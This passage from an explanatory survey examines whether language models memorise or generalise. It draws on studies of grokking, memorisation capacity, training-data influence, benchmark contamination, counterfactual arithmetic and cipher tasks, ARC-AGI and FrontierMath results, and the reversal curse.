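The method selects directions by their effect on what the model writes, so they would be expected to affect the model's reports. The results on reasoning are more informative. The method can also name only single-token concepts, and it lists them without showing how they are related. For example, a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what has eight legs. Gurnee and colleagues think this may explain some of the failed swaps. For number words, they can't tell whether the model calculates with small numbers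 outside the shared directions or represents them in a form the method misses. The method sometimes works well with larger numbers. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the list showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

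## Separating learned structure from memorised text

A language model that gives the right answer may be applying a rule or repeating something it stored. One check is to search its training text for the question, but most developers keep that text secret, and the public collections are enormous. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a 52-terabyte searchable index of the roughly 6 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3. Even a complete search for exact matches would miss a paraphrase that taught the model the same answer.

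These problems don't arise with the small transformer that learned to add modulo 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers chose which ones it trained on.

### From memorised sums to a rule

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network on 30% of the sums and tested it on the rest. The network memorised the training sums long before it could answer the others. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

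The rule it learned places numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, counting up by one moves the position by $k/113$ of a full turn, which is an angle of $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle. If the two numbers $a$ and $b$ have the angles $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, its attention and feed-forward layers combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

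$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v, \qquad \sin(u+v) = \sin u\cos v + \cos u\sin v$$

The last step gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is approximately a weighted sum over several frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. For 55 + 71 with $k = 14$, we can measure positions in steps of 1/113 of a turn. 55 is at 55 × 14 = 770 steps, which is 92 steps past six full turns. In the same way, 71 is at 90. Adding 92 and 90 gives 182, which is 69 steps past a full turn. The correct answer modulo 113, 13, is also at 69, so its cosine is 1. The cosine for 21 is almost as high, at 0.998, because 21 is eight numbers after 13 and 8 × 14 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. The network avoids confusing the two by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have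 equal weight, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores only about 1.4.

When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these frequencies from the output scores, the loss rose substantially, but it fell by 70% when they removed everything else. They then used two measures to track the rule's development. *Restricted loss* is the loss when the scores contain only the five frequencies, so it falls as the rule improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums without those frequencies, so it is low when the network can answer from memory.

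| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

During the middle period, the network came to depend on the rule even for sums it had already memorised, but its test results barely changed. The results improved only when the network lost the memorised answers, presumably because those answers had been interfering. The cause seems to be *weight decay*, a part of training that keeps shrinking the parameters. This favours the rule because it requires smaller parameters than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

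*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a theory that memorising and generalising circuits compete in this way. The theory correctly predicted that a network could also go back to memorising if trained further on too few examples. But Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only because they had already worked out the rule the network ended up learning. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) explains that some networks solve the same task with a different rule, nicknamed the "Pizza" algorithm, so even on this task researchers can't assume they know which rule to look for.

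### How much a model can store

Nobody has a complete description of what a language model has learned, so a similar measure isn't available. But researchers can estimate how much text a model has room to memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from the fact that a model can be used to compress text. If it gives a passage a probability of $p$, a compression program needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store the passage. They count as memorised only the bits that the model saves compared with a reference model, usually one trained on much more text:

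$$\text{mem}(x) = -\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the model under study needs 30, the model under study has memorised 70 bits of it. The comparison is necessary because a model can produce text it never stored. Morris and colleagues give the example of $2^{100}$, which has 31 digits. A model that can do the calculation will assign those digits a high probability, but if the reference model can do it too, very little of the number counts as memorised.

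"How much do language models memorize?" measured how much a model can memorise by training small models on sequences of 64 tokens chosen at random from 2,048. Such sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each token takes 11 bits to store, so each sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and adding more sequences did not raise it. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences.

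At that rate, the larger Olmo 3 could store about 115 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. It was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, so this is about a fiftieth of a bit per token. Recording a token takes 2 bits even when a good model predicts it with a probability of 1/4. The model therefore can't have memorised more than a small part of its training text, though that part could include passages that occur many times.

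The capacity figure is uncertain. Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of 2 bits, which was based on artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-token test on its own small models and gets 0.78 bits. All of these figures are too low for wholesale memorisation. But limited capacity isn't evidence against surface statistics, because a table of which words tend to occur together is also far smaller than the text it came from. The formula would count these word patterns as generalisation, since the reference model would have learned them too.

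Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text. The models began to get better at predicting new text only when the training set became too large to memorise. The team calls this grokking too, although here the improvement came from adding data, while in modular addition it came from repeating the same data.

The web-text experiments also cast doubt on a common test for memorisation, which is to give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it completes the passage exactly. When the training set was large enough and contained no duplicates, the models completed training passages about as often as passages outside the training set, so an exact completion was not evidence of memorisation.

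Another test uses a model's loss on a passage to infer whether the passage was in its training set. Morris and colleagues predict that, for an average passage, this test will do no better than guessing once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 trained on about 184 tokens per parameter. Outsiders therefore have no reliable way to reconstruct a secret training set from a model's behaviour.

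### Common numbers and rare numbers

A model that had learned to multiply should do equally well with 23 and 24, even if 24 is more common in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often each number occurred in the Pile, the public collection of text it was trained on. The gap in the table is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. For multiplication and addition, the term is the first number, and for the time questions it is the number together with the unit. Each prompt contained eight solved examples.

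| Task | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 |

Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times, so the model had many chances to learn about them. The large gap in multiplication is hard to explain if the model used a procedure that works equally well for any two numbers. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero to the end, and the model seems to have learned that as a rule.

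Razeghi and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim. One confounder is that round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common and easy to multiply. An accuracy gap between common and rare numbers could also appear if the model had one general method but represented rare numbers less precisely. The measure is not very informative when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, because there is little room for a gap. A model that gets nearly every two-digit product right would show almost no gap, even if it had memorised them all.

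How much frequency matters probably depends on the task. *Too Big to Think* (2025) cites a finding that models do better on knowledge questions when their predictions follow the frequencies in their training data, but better on reasoning questions when their predictions depart from those frequencies.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

The most direct way to find out whether a document contributed to an answer is to remove it, train the model again and compare. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with an *influence function*:

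$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, $L(x)$ is the loss on document $x$, and $\nabla$ is the rate at which each changes with the model's parameters. $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves, which affects how far the parameters would move if the document had slightly more weight. Suppose the model has one parameter, increasing it raises $f$ at a rate of 2 and lowers $L(x)$ at a rate of 3, and $H$ is 4. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5, which is positive because the change that helps predict the document also makes the answer more likely.

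Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its answer to each of 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations.

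For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, it appeared 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found documents in the sample with the answer to at least one step, but none of these ranked in the top 500.

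The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to explain or apply a method. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes `(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)` and textbook problems that use the same formula. At least one such document was among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. This mostly didn't happen with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

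Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by drawing on procedures learned from many documents. Their results are good evidence that the models weren't retrieving complete solutions, but weaker evidence about the individual steps. If thousands of documents contain 3 × 7 = 21, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each would have little influence even if the model had memorised that product. But this objection doesn't explain why documents with the slope formula ranked so highly, since many documents contain that formula too.

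The sample of 2.5 billion tokens was a small part of the training data, so it may have missed the most important documents. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such basic arithmetic. They also left out the later fine-tuning data and held attention fixed. Some of the correlation between questions came from how the documents laid out their steps, so the models may have learned part of their style of working from them, as well as the mathematics.

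Controlled training runs avoid the approximations in influence estimates. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the open OLMo 2 data, with material added for many experiments. The run used 210 billion of the collection's 3.9 trillion shuffled tokens, leaving plenty of comparable text the model never processed. This gives a much cleaner comparison than an influence estimate, but researchers have to decide before training what to test.

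### When the test is in the training set

Developers usually look for *contamination*, meaning test questions in the training data, by searching for shared strings of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked instead for *semantic duplicates*, which are training examples that don't share a test question's wording but would teach a model how to solve it. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to flatten a nested list, and the training data for Olmo 3 contained a different program for the same task.

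Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's later training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data for duplicates of benchmark questions. They used a text-similarity measure to find candidates and another language model to judge them. Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from the programming site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of these duplicates. The search also found exact copies of about half the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

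Some of the duplicates are weaker evidence of memorisation than they seem, because flattening a list is a standard exercise that a person learning Python would also have done. Spiesberger and colleagues tested what a model gains from such examples by splitting MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories, into two halves and training Olmo 3 on variations of one half. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, so it hadn't just stored answers. Accuracy on another set of mystery stories stayed at about 28%. They call this *shallow generalisation*, because the improvement extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related ones.

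The label may be premature. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the second set of stories to begin with, and those stories may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. The best-matched comparison was between MBPP and HumanEval, which are both sets of Python exercises, and the model already did reasonably well on HumanEval. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised its HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, which looks like real transfer, though perhaps only to very similar exercises.

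The researchers also mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training examples at roughly the rate they had found for MBPP, four duplicates of each question per 10,000 examples. For Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, accuracy on the unseen half was 10 to 11 points higher than without the duplicates. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without them got worse. A benchmark gain of this size could therefore come from practice on its kind of question. The model would still learn something, but much less than one would infer from the score.

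### Minimal pairs

The EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) benchmark tries to separate knowledge of the world from word association. Each question combines two contexts that differ as little as possible with two continuations that do the same. A question in this style might start with "The door is in front of Mia", followed by either "She turns left" or "She turns right". The continuations are "The door is now on her right" and "The door is now on her left". A model should assign a higher probability to the first continuation after the left turn and to the second after the right turn.

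The same continuation appears with both contexts, so how common its words are doesn't matter. In this example, a model that relied on repeated words would match "left" with "left" and get both wrong. The items cover 11 areas, including spatial relations and social behaviour such as helping and deceiving. Researchers can make new versions by changing the people, objects and places.

In tests on 4,374 items, all 20 open models did worse than people, and their results varied greatly between areas. The benchmark appeared in May 2024 and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current systems. Even a high score would leave some doubt, because although minimal pairs control for simple associations, a model could still have learned from text that "turns left" often precedes "on her right" in descriptions of this kind. To test whether it tracks directions more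 generally, researchers would need longer sequences of turns, or the interventions they used on board-game models.

### Learning a rule from stored examples

An answer can depend on training text and still come from reasoning, because a model has to learn a procedure from something. The modular addition network was trained on only about 3,800 sums. It memorised them all first, then learned a rule that worked on nearly all of the other 9,000. A list of the training sums that influenced its answers wouldn't have shown how many other sums the rule worked on.

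Language models can also learn a general rule from facts they have memorised. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), researchers trained language models to memorise pairs of names joined by a meaningless token. They then taught the models what the token meant by training them on 50 of the memorised pairs, with the relation phrased in ordinary language. The models could then retrieve other memorised facts and handle phrasings they hadn't been taught. Models that had memorised the facts better also generalised better.

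In large models, general methods don't necessarily replace memorised patterns permanently. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) follows Olmo 3 and Apertus, two model families with open training data, through pretraining. In one test, the prompt contains examples with reversed labels, such as favourable reviews marked "negative". A model that learns from the prompt should continue the reversal, while one that relies on familiar patterns will use the normal labels. The models switched back and forth between these behaviours during training. The larger Olmo 3 generalised better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. Apertus's scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout pretraining, so they didn't reveal these changes.

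## How models perform on altered and new problems

Someone who can't search a model's training text can still test the model on a changed problem, such as tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board, where a list of moves for the usual board is useless. What a good score shows depends on how much the problem has changed.

| What changes | Example | What a good score rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
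| Details of a known problem | New numbers in a school maths question | A stored answer to that question | A stored template for that type of question |
| Rules of a familiar task | Adding in base 9 | A method that works only under the usual rules | Earlier practice with the unusual rules |
| The whole problem | A game without instructions | A stored solution | Practice on similar problems |

Low scores are harder to interpret, because the new version may simply be more difficult.

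### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems so widely used that some of its questions may have ended up in training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They asked 25 models to solve the problems step by step. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

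This part of the evidence is fairly weak. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions. With only 100 original questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 2 points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are no longer statistically significant under a test that allows for this. The agreement between models doesn't add much, since they all answered the same 100 originals and would all have benefited if those had easy numbers.

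Adding clauses had a much larger effect. The table shows average accuracy on the new versions, on versions with two more relevant clauses, and on versions with a clause that doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
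| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Their arithmetic and the rest of their method were right. They seem to have relied on the heuristic of using every number in a word problem, which works for nearly all textbook questions. Giving the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause mostly didn't help, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

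OpenAI trained o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering. Adding relevant clauses no longer lowered the score, but adding irrelevant ones still lowered it by 15 points. When a question gave the current prices of some school supplies and mentioned that they had been 10% cheaper last year, the model took 10% off and answered \$261.90 instead of \$291.

Some of the irrelevant clauses are more ambiguous. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a person might well wonder why the question mentions it, so part of the drop may come from models guessing what the question-setter wanted. The results support the claim that models often chose operations from familiar cues in the wording. Mirzadeh and colleagues go further and conclude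 that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically, but a model could choose operations from such cues and still have a general method for doing the arithmetic.

### Adding in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used eleven *counterfactual tasks*, which keep a task the same but change its rules. One was adding two-digit numbers in a base other than ten. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. For 45 + 38, the right column adds up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so 4 is written and 1 is carried. The left column is then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which makes the answer 84, where base 10 would give 83. Anyone who understands carrying needs to change only the number at which it happens.

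A model might fail because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number after a given one, which is easy but has a different answer in each base. The table shows results for GPT-4, which they asked to think step by step.

| Base | Next number | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
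| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 usually identified the base correctly but still got most of the base-9 sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but much rarer. This resembles the effect of number frequency that Razeghi and colleagues found in multiplication.

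The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 placed objects on a map correctly 98% of the time with the usual compass directions, but only 9% of the time when the instructions rotated them by 180 degrees, although it could state the new directions perfectly. Its accuracy at predicting what Python programs would do fell from 73.5% to 24.8% when they were written in an invented version of the language that counts list items from 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy on a logic task fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

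Wu and colleagues point out that some of these versions may be inherently harder. For example, sums in base 9 tend to have more digits, and base 11 has an extra digit to learn, which is partly why they used bases both below and above ten. They conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual rules. As evidence of memorisation, they note that accuracy for four-digit numbers fell only to 83.4% in base 10 but to 14.6% in base 9. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can hardly have stored the answers. Its training probably gave it far more practice with the steps of ordinary addition.

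These models date from early 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The design is still useful because it can distinguish failing to understand the new rule from failing to apply it.

### Ciphers and likely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding works the same way whatever the message says, so a model that had fully learned the procedure should do as well on nonsense as on ordinary sentences. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (*Embers of Autoregression*, 2023) tested this with sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely version of each ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled its words to make an even less likely one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages and 13% of the least likely ones.

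McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from next-token training. For an input $x$, a statistical predictor favours the output $y$ with the highest

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

$P(x \mid y)$ is how well the output fits the cipher, and $P(y)$ is how likely it is as text. With perfect knowledge of the cipher, only one output would fit and $P(y)$ wouldn't matter. Suppose a model's knowledge is slightly imperfect, so that the nonsense word "rakibo" fits only 50 times as well as the real word "ranker". If "ranker" is 1,000 times as likely to appear in text, the model will give it 20 times the probability of "rakibo". McCoy and colleagues claim that models' errors should look as if the models calculated these two quantities separately, not that they actually do.

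In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" by shifting each letter back three places, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". It described the procedure correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". It got the second word right, though that word doesn't resemble anything in English, but gave an English word in place of "rakibo".

Performance also depended on how common the task was. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while other shifts are rare. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same message with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

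In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The gap in performance between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. The gap returned on harder tasks. The model was better at sorting a list alphabetically than in reverse when every word began with "i", and a shift of 12 was again harder than a shift of 13 when the message was unlikely.

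o1-preview was still much more accurate when the answer was likely text. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely, and it tended to write more hidden reasoning for the unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may be biased towards likely text while it writes its reasoning, or when it chooses between lines of reasoning.

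*CipherBank* (2025) shows some signs of the same effect. All the models it tested made many errors on names in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a model that fills gaps with likely text would probably get them wrong. However, the models also failed at the reasoning these ciphers require, so a preference for likely text can't fully explain their errors.

### Pulleys described in code

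The cipher tests concern a procedure that a model can write out. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, instead used pulley systems, which psychologists have used to study how people picture a machine in their heads. A system with a *mechanical advantage* of 4 lets someone lift a weight with a quarter of the force, by pulling four times as much rope. The advantage depends on how the ropes and pulleys are connected, so it can't be worked out just by counting the parts.

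Robertson and Wolff tested GPT-4, GPT-4 Vision, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, giving them the code for drawing each system instead of a picture. The researchers thought it unlikely that the models had trained on problems in this form, but couldn't rule it out. They added pulleys that only redirect the rope, along with unconnected parts as distractors.

In the first study, the models had to estimate each pulley system's mechanical advantage, which ranged from 1 to 5. They were exactly right 23.1% to 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates tended to rise with the true value, most clearly for GPT-4o. But the number of pulleys in the working system predicted the estimates best, and when Robertson and Wolff controlled for this and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still clearly rose with the true advantage. The models seem mostly to have counted pulleys. To do that,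 they had to tell the working parts from the distractors, so they weren't responding only to the length of the code.

The second study paired each working system with one made of the same parts in random places. The models picked the working system as having the greater mechanical advantage 80.7% of the time, although the reasons they gave were often wrong. For example, GPT-4's explanation for one choice was that the system had more pulleys, but both systems had three.

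In the third study, the ropes and pulleys of the faulty system were connected, but pulling the rope put no force on the weight. Robertson and Wolff tested only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which chose correctly 55.3% and 46.3% of the time, an average of 50.8%, or about what guessing would give. GPT-4o scored slightly above chance, but its score didn't reflect a reliable grasp of particular systems, because it didn't do well on the same pairs when the researchers swapped left and right.

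So the models could detect disorder but not a broken connection. This is consistent with their representing roughly where the parts are, but not coherently enough to follow a force through them. They may also have had trouble following a rope through a list of coordinates, which is hard for people too, and the study can't separate that from a failure to understand pulleys. It also didn't include any later models trained specifically to reason.

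### Problems without a known precedent

Recent progress is clearest on problems whose solutions a model can't have looked up. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests built around unfamiliar rules. In ARC-AGI-1, a model gets a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions, so the model also has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is.

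People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's page *Claude Opus 5*. In September, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Test set-up for GPT-6 Astra | Score |
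|---|---|
| Standard harness, the same for every developer's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness, with OpenAI's own features for managing context | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes each state of the game to the model and carries out its moves. "Context" is the text the model can currently read, including any record of earlier moves. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The gap between the two scores shows how much the result depends on the software around the model. It doesn't reflect progress over time, since both scores come from the same day.

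FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and that Epoch now considers the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may therefore explain some of the early failures, but they can't account for most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

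These scores are very hard to explain if such systems only repeat stored answers. A game without instructions and a research-level problem both require a model to combine what it knows in a way that fits the case. But a new problem can require familiar skills. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar games, and a proof can combine well-known techniques in a new order. People also solve new problems with old techniques, so relying on familiar skills doesn't make the ability less real, though it does make a high score on one family of games weaker evidence about tasks that have little in common with games.

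### What written reasoning hides

Leading systems also undergo reinforcement learning, so their high scores can't show how much next-token prediction contributed. The scores also don't show that a model has an internal intuition, since it may solve a hard problem by writing out many steps that it couldn't combine internally.

One example from the cipher study shows how much writing out the steps can matter. GPT-4o decoded a message correctly when it listed every letter with its replacement. When asked to encode a message, it skipped the list and wrote "muut jkkjy hxotm puze", which decodes to "goon deeds bring joty". The intended message was presumably "good deeds bring joy".

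*Think Fast* (2026) measures what leading models can do without writing any reasoning. One of its tasks is a chain of lookups, in which each result gives the next item to look up. If A points to F and F points to C, getting from A to C takes two hops. The best models could reliably follow five or six hops. They had to do this inside the network, so it is better evidence of internal computation than a solved FrontierMath problem, even though the task is much simpler. It still doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because reinforcement learning may also have changed what these models compute internally.

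### Slips and missing abilities

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker actually produces when tired or distracted. Wu and colleagues apply the distinction to their tasks. They expect people would also make more mistakes in base 9 when rushed, but could get the sums right with enough time. A model's wrong answer could likewise be an error in carrying out a method it has, as with the taxi model that had a mostly accurate map but lost track of its location after detours.

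A small change in the prompt may improve performance when a model has an ability but uses it unreliably. Adding sixteen solved examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that GPT-4 already had most of what it needed. But the gains were levelling off by then, and accuracy was still more than 11 points lower than in base 10.

*Think Fast* includes a task named after the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to work out where Sally will look for an object that Anne moved while Sally was away. GPT-5.4's normalised score on this task was only 21.9, but it rose by 14 to 22 points when the researchers repeated the question in the prompt. Repetition adds no information, so the low score must have understated what the model could do. Repeating the question doesn't always help, since it lowered GPT-4o's score on the same task and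 GPT-5.4's on another.

A longer problem has more points at which a small error can spoil the answer. In *CogniLoad* (2025), which uses logic puzzles of adjustable length, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of puzzles of length 20, 87% at length 50, 56% at length 100 and 27% at length 250. Accuracy fell faster than it would if each unit of length had the same independent chance of causing an error, in which case 97% at length 20 would lead to about 68% at length 250. So either errors become more frequent as the puzzle grows, or the method that evidently worked on short puzzles stops working on long ones.

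Other failures don't look like slips, which should be fairly random and become rarer with hints or another attempt. The models that subtracted the small kiwis made the same mistake for the same reason, and usually still made it when given eight solved versions of the question. Random slips also can't easily explain the pulley results. The models did well when the parts were scattered but no better than chance when the parts were wrongly connected, even though each diagram had the same number of parts to read.

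## How pretrained models generalise from new information

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by teaching it something small and new, then seeing what else changes. Suppose a model learns from one sentence that Ada Mensah lives in Lagos. If it can then name the country she lives in, it has connected the sentence to what it already represented about Lagos, whereas a model that can only repeat the sentence has stored an isolated pattern. The inductive bias probe applied this idea to networks trained for a single task. With pretrained language models, researchers usually add the new material by *fine-tuning*, or training the model a little further on a small set of examples.

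### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters, on facts about made-up celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. They then asked the model about the facts in both orders.

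| Order in the training sentences | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse order, when the training data had put a celebrity's name first and the question gave the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Smaller versions of GPT-3 gave the same result. The training data also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, so the model could have learned that such sentences are reversible, but this didn't help.

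Berglund and colleagues call this the *reversal curse*, and they found signs of it in facts about real people. When asked for a celebrity's parent, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because they asked the reverse question only about pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly.

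A model like GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training signal explains why models fail to reverse statements they learned in training. When the model predicts the film from the name, the error passes back to the activations at "Barrington" and trains the model to retrieve the film there. But the model has to predict the name before the film has appeared, so nothing trains it to retrieve the name from the film.

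Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in text. On reversed questions, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, so that the film would come before "Daphne Barrington". These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing power. But reverse training gives the model practice in both directions rather than getting it to infer one direction from the other.

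### A city identified by its distances

In other experiments, models generalised much further from new information. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave five cities codenames such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from known cities. One training example might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. This only places the city on a circle around Sydney, so the model has to combine several examples to work out that it is Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't rely on a near neighbour.

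After about 5,000 examples per city, the model named the right city 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the city's country and food, although the training data mentioned neither. When the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%. To check that the model wasn't just naming famous cities, the researchers also tested it with the wrong codenames, and it gave the same answers much less often.

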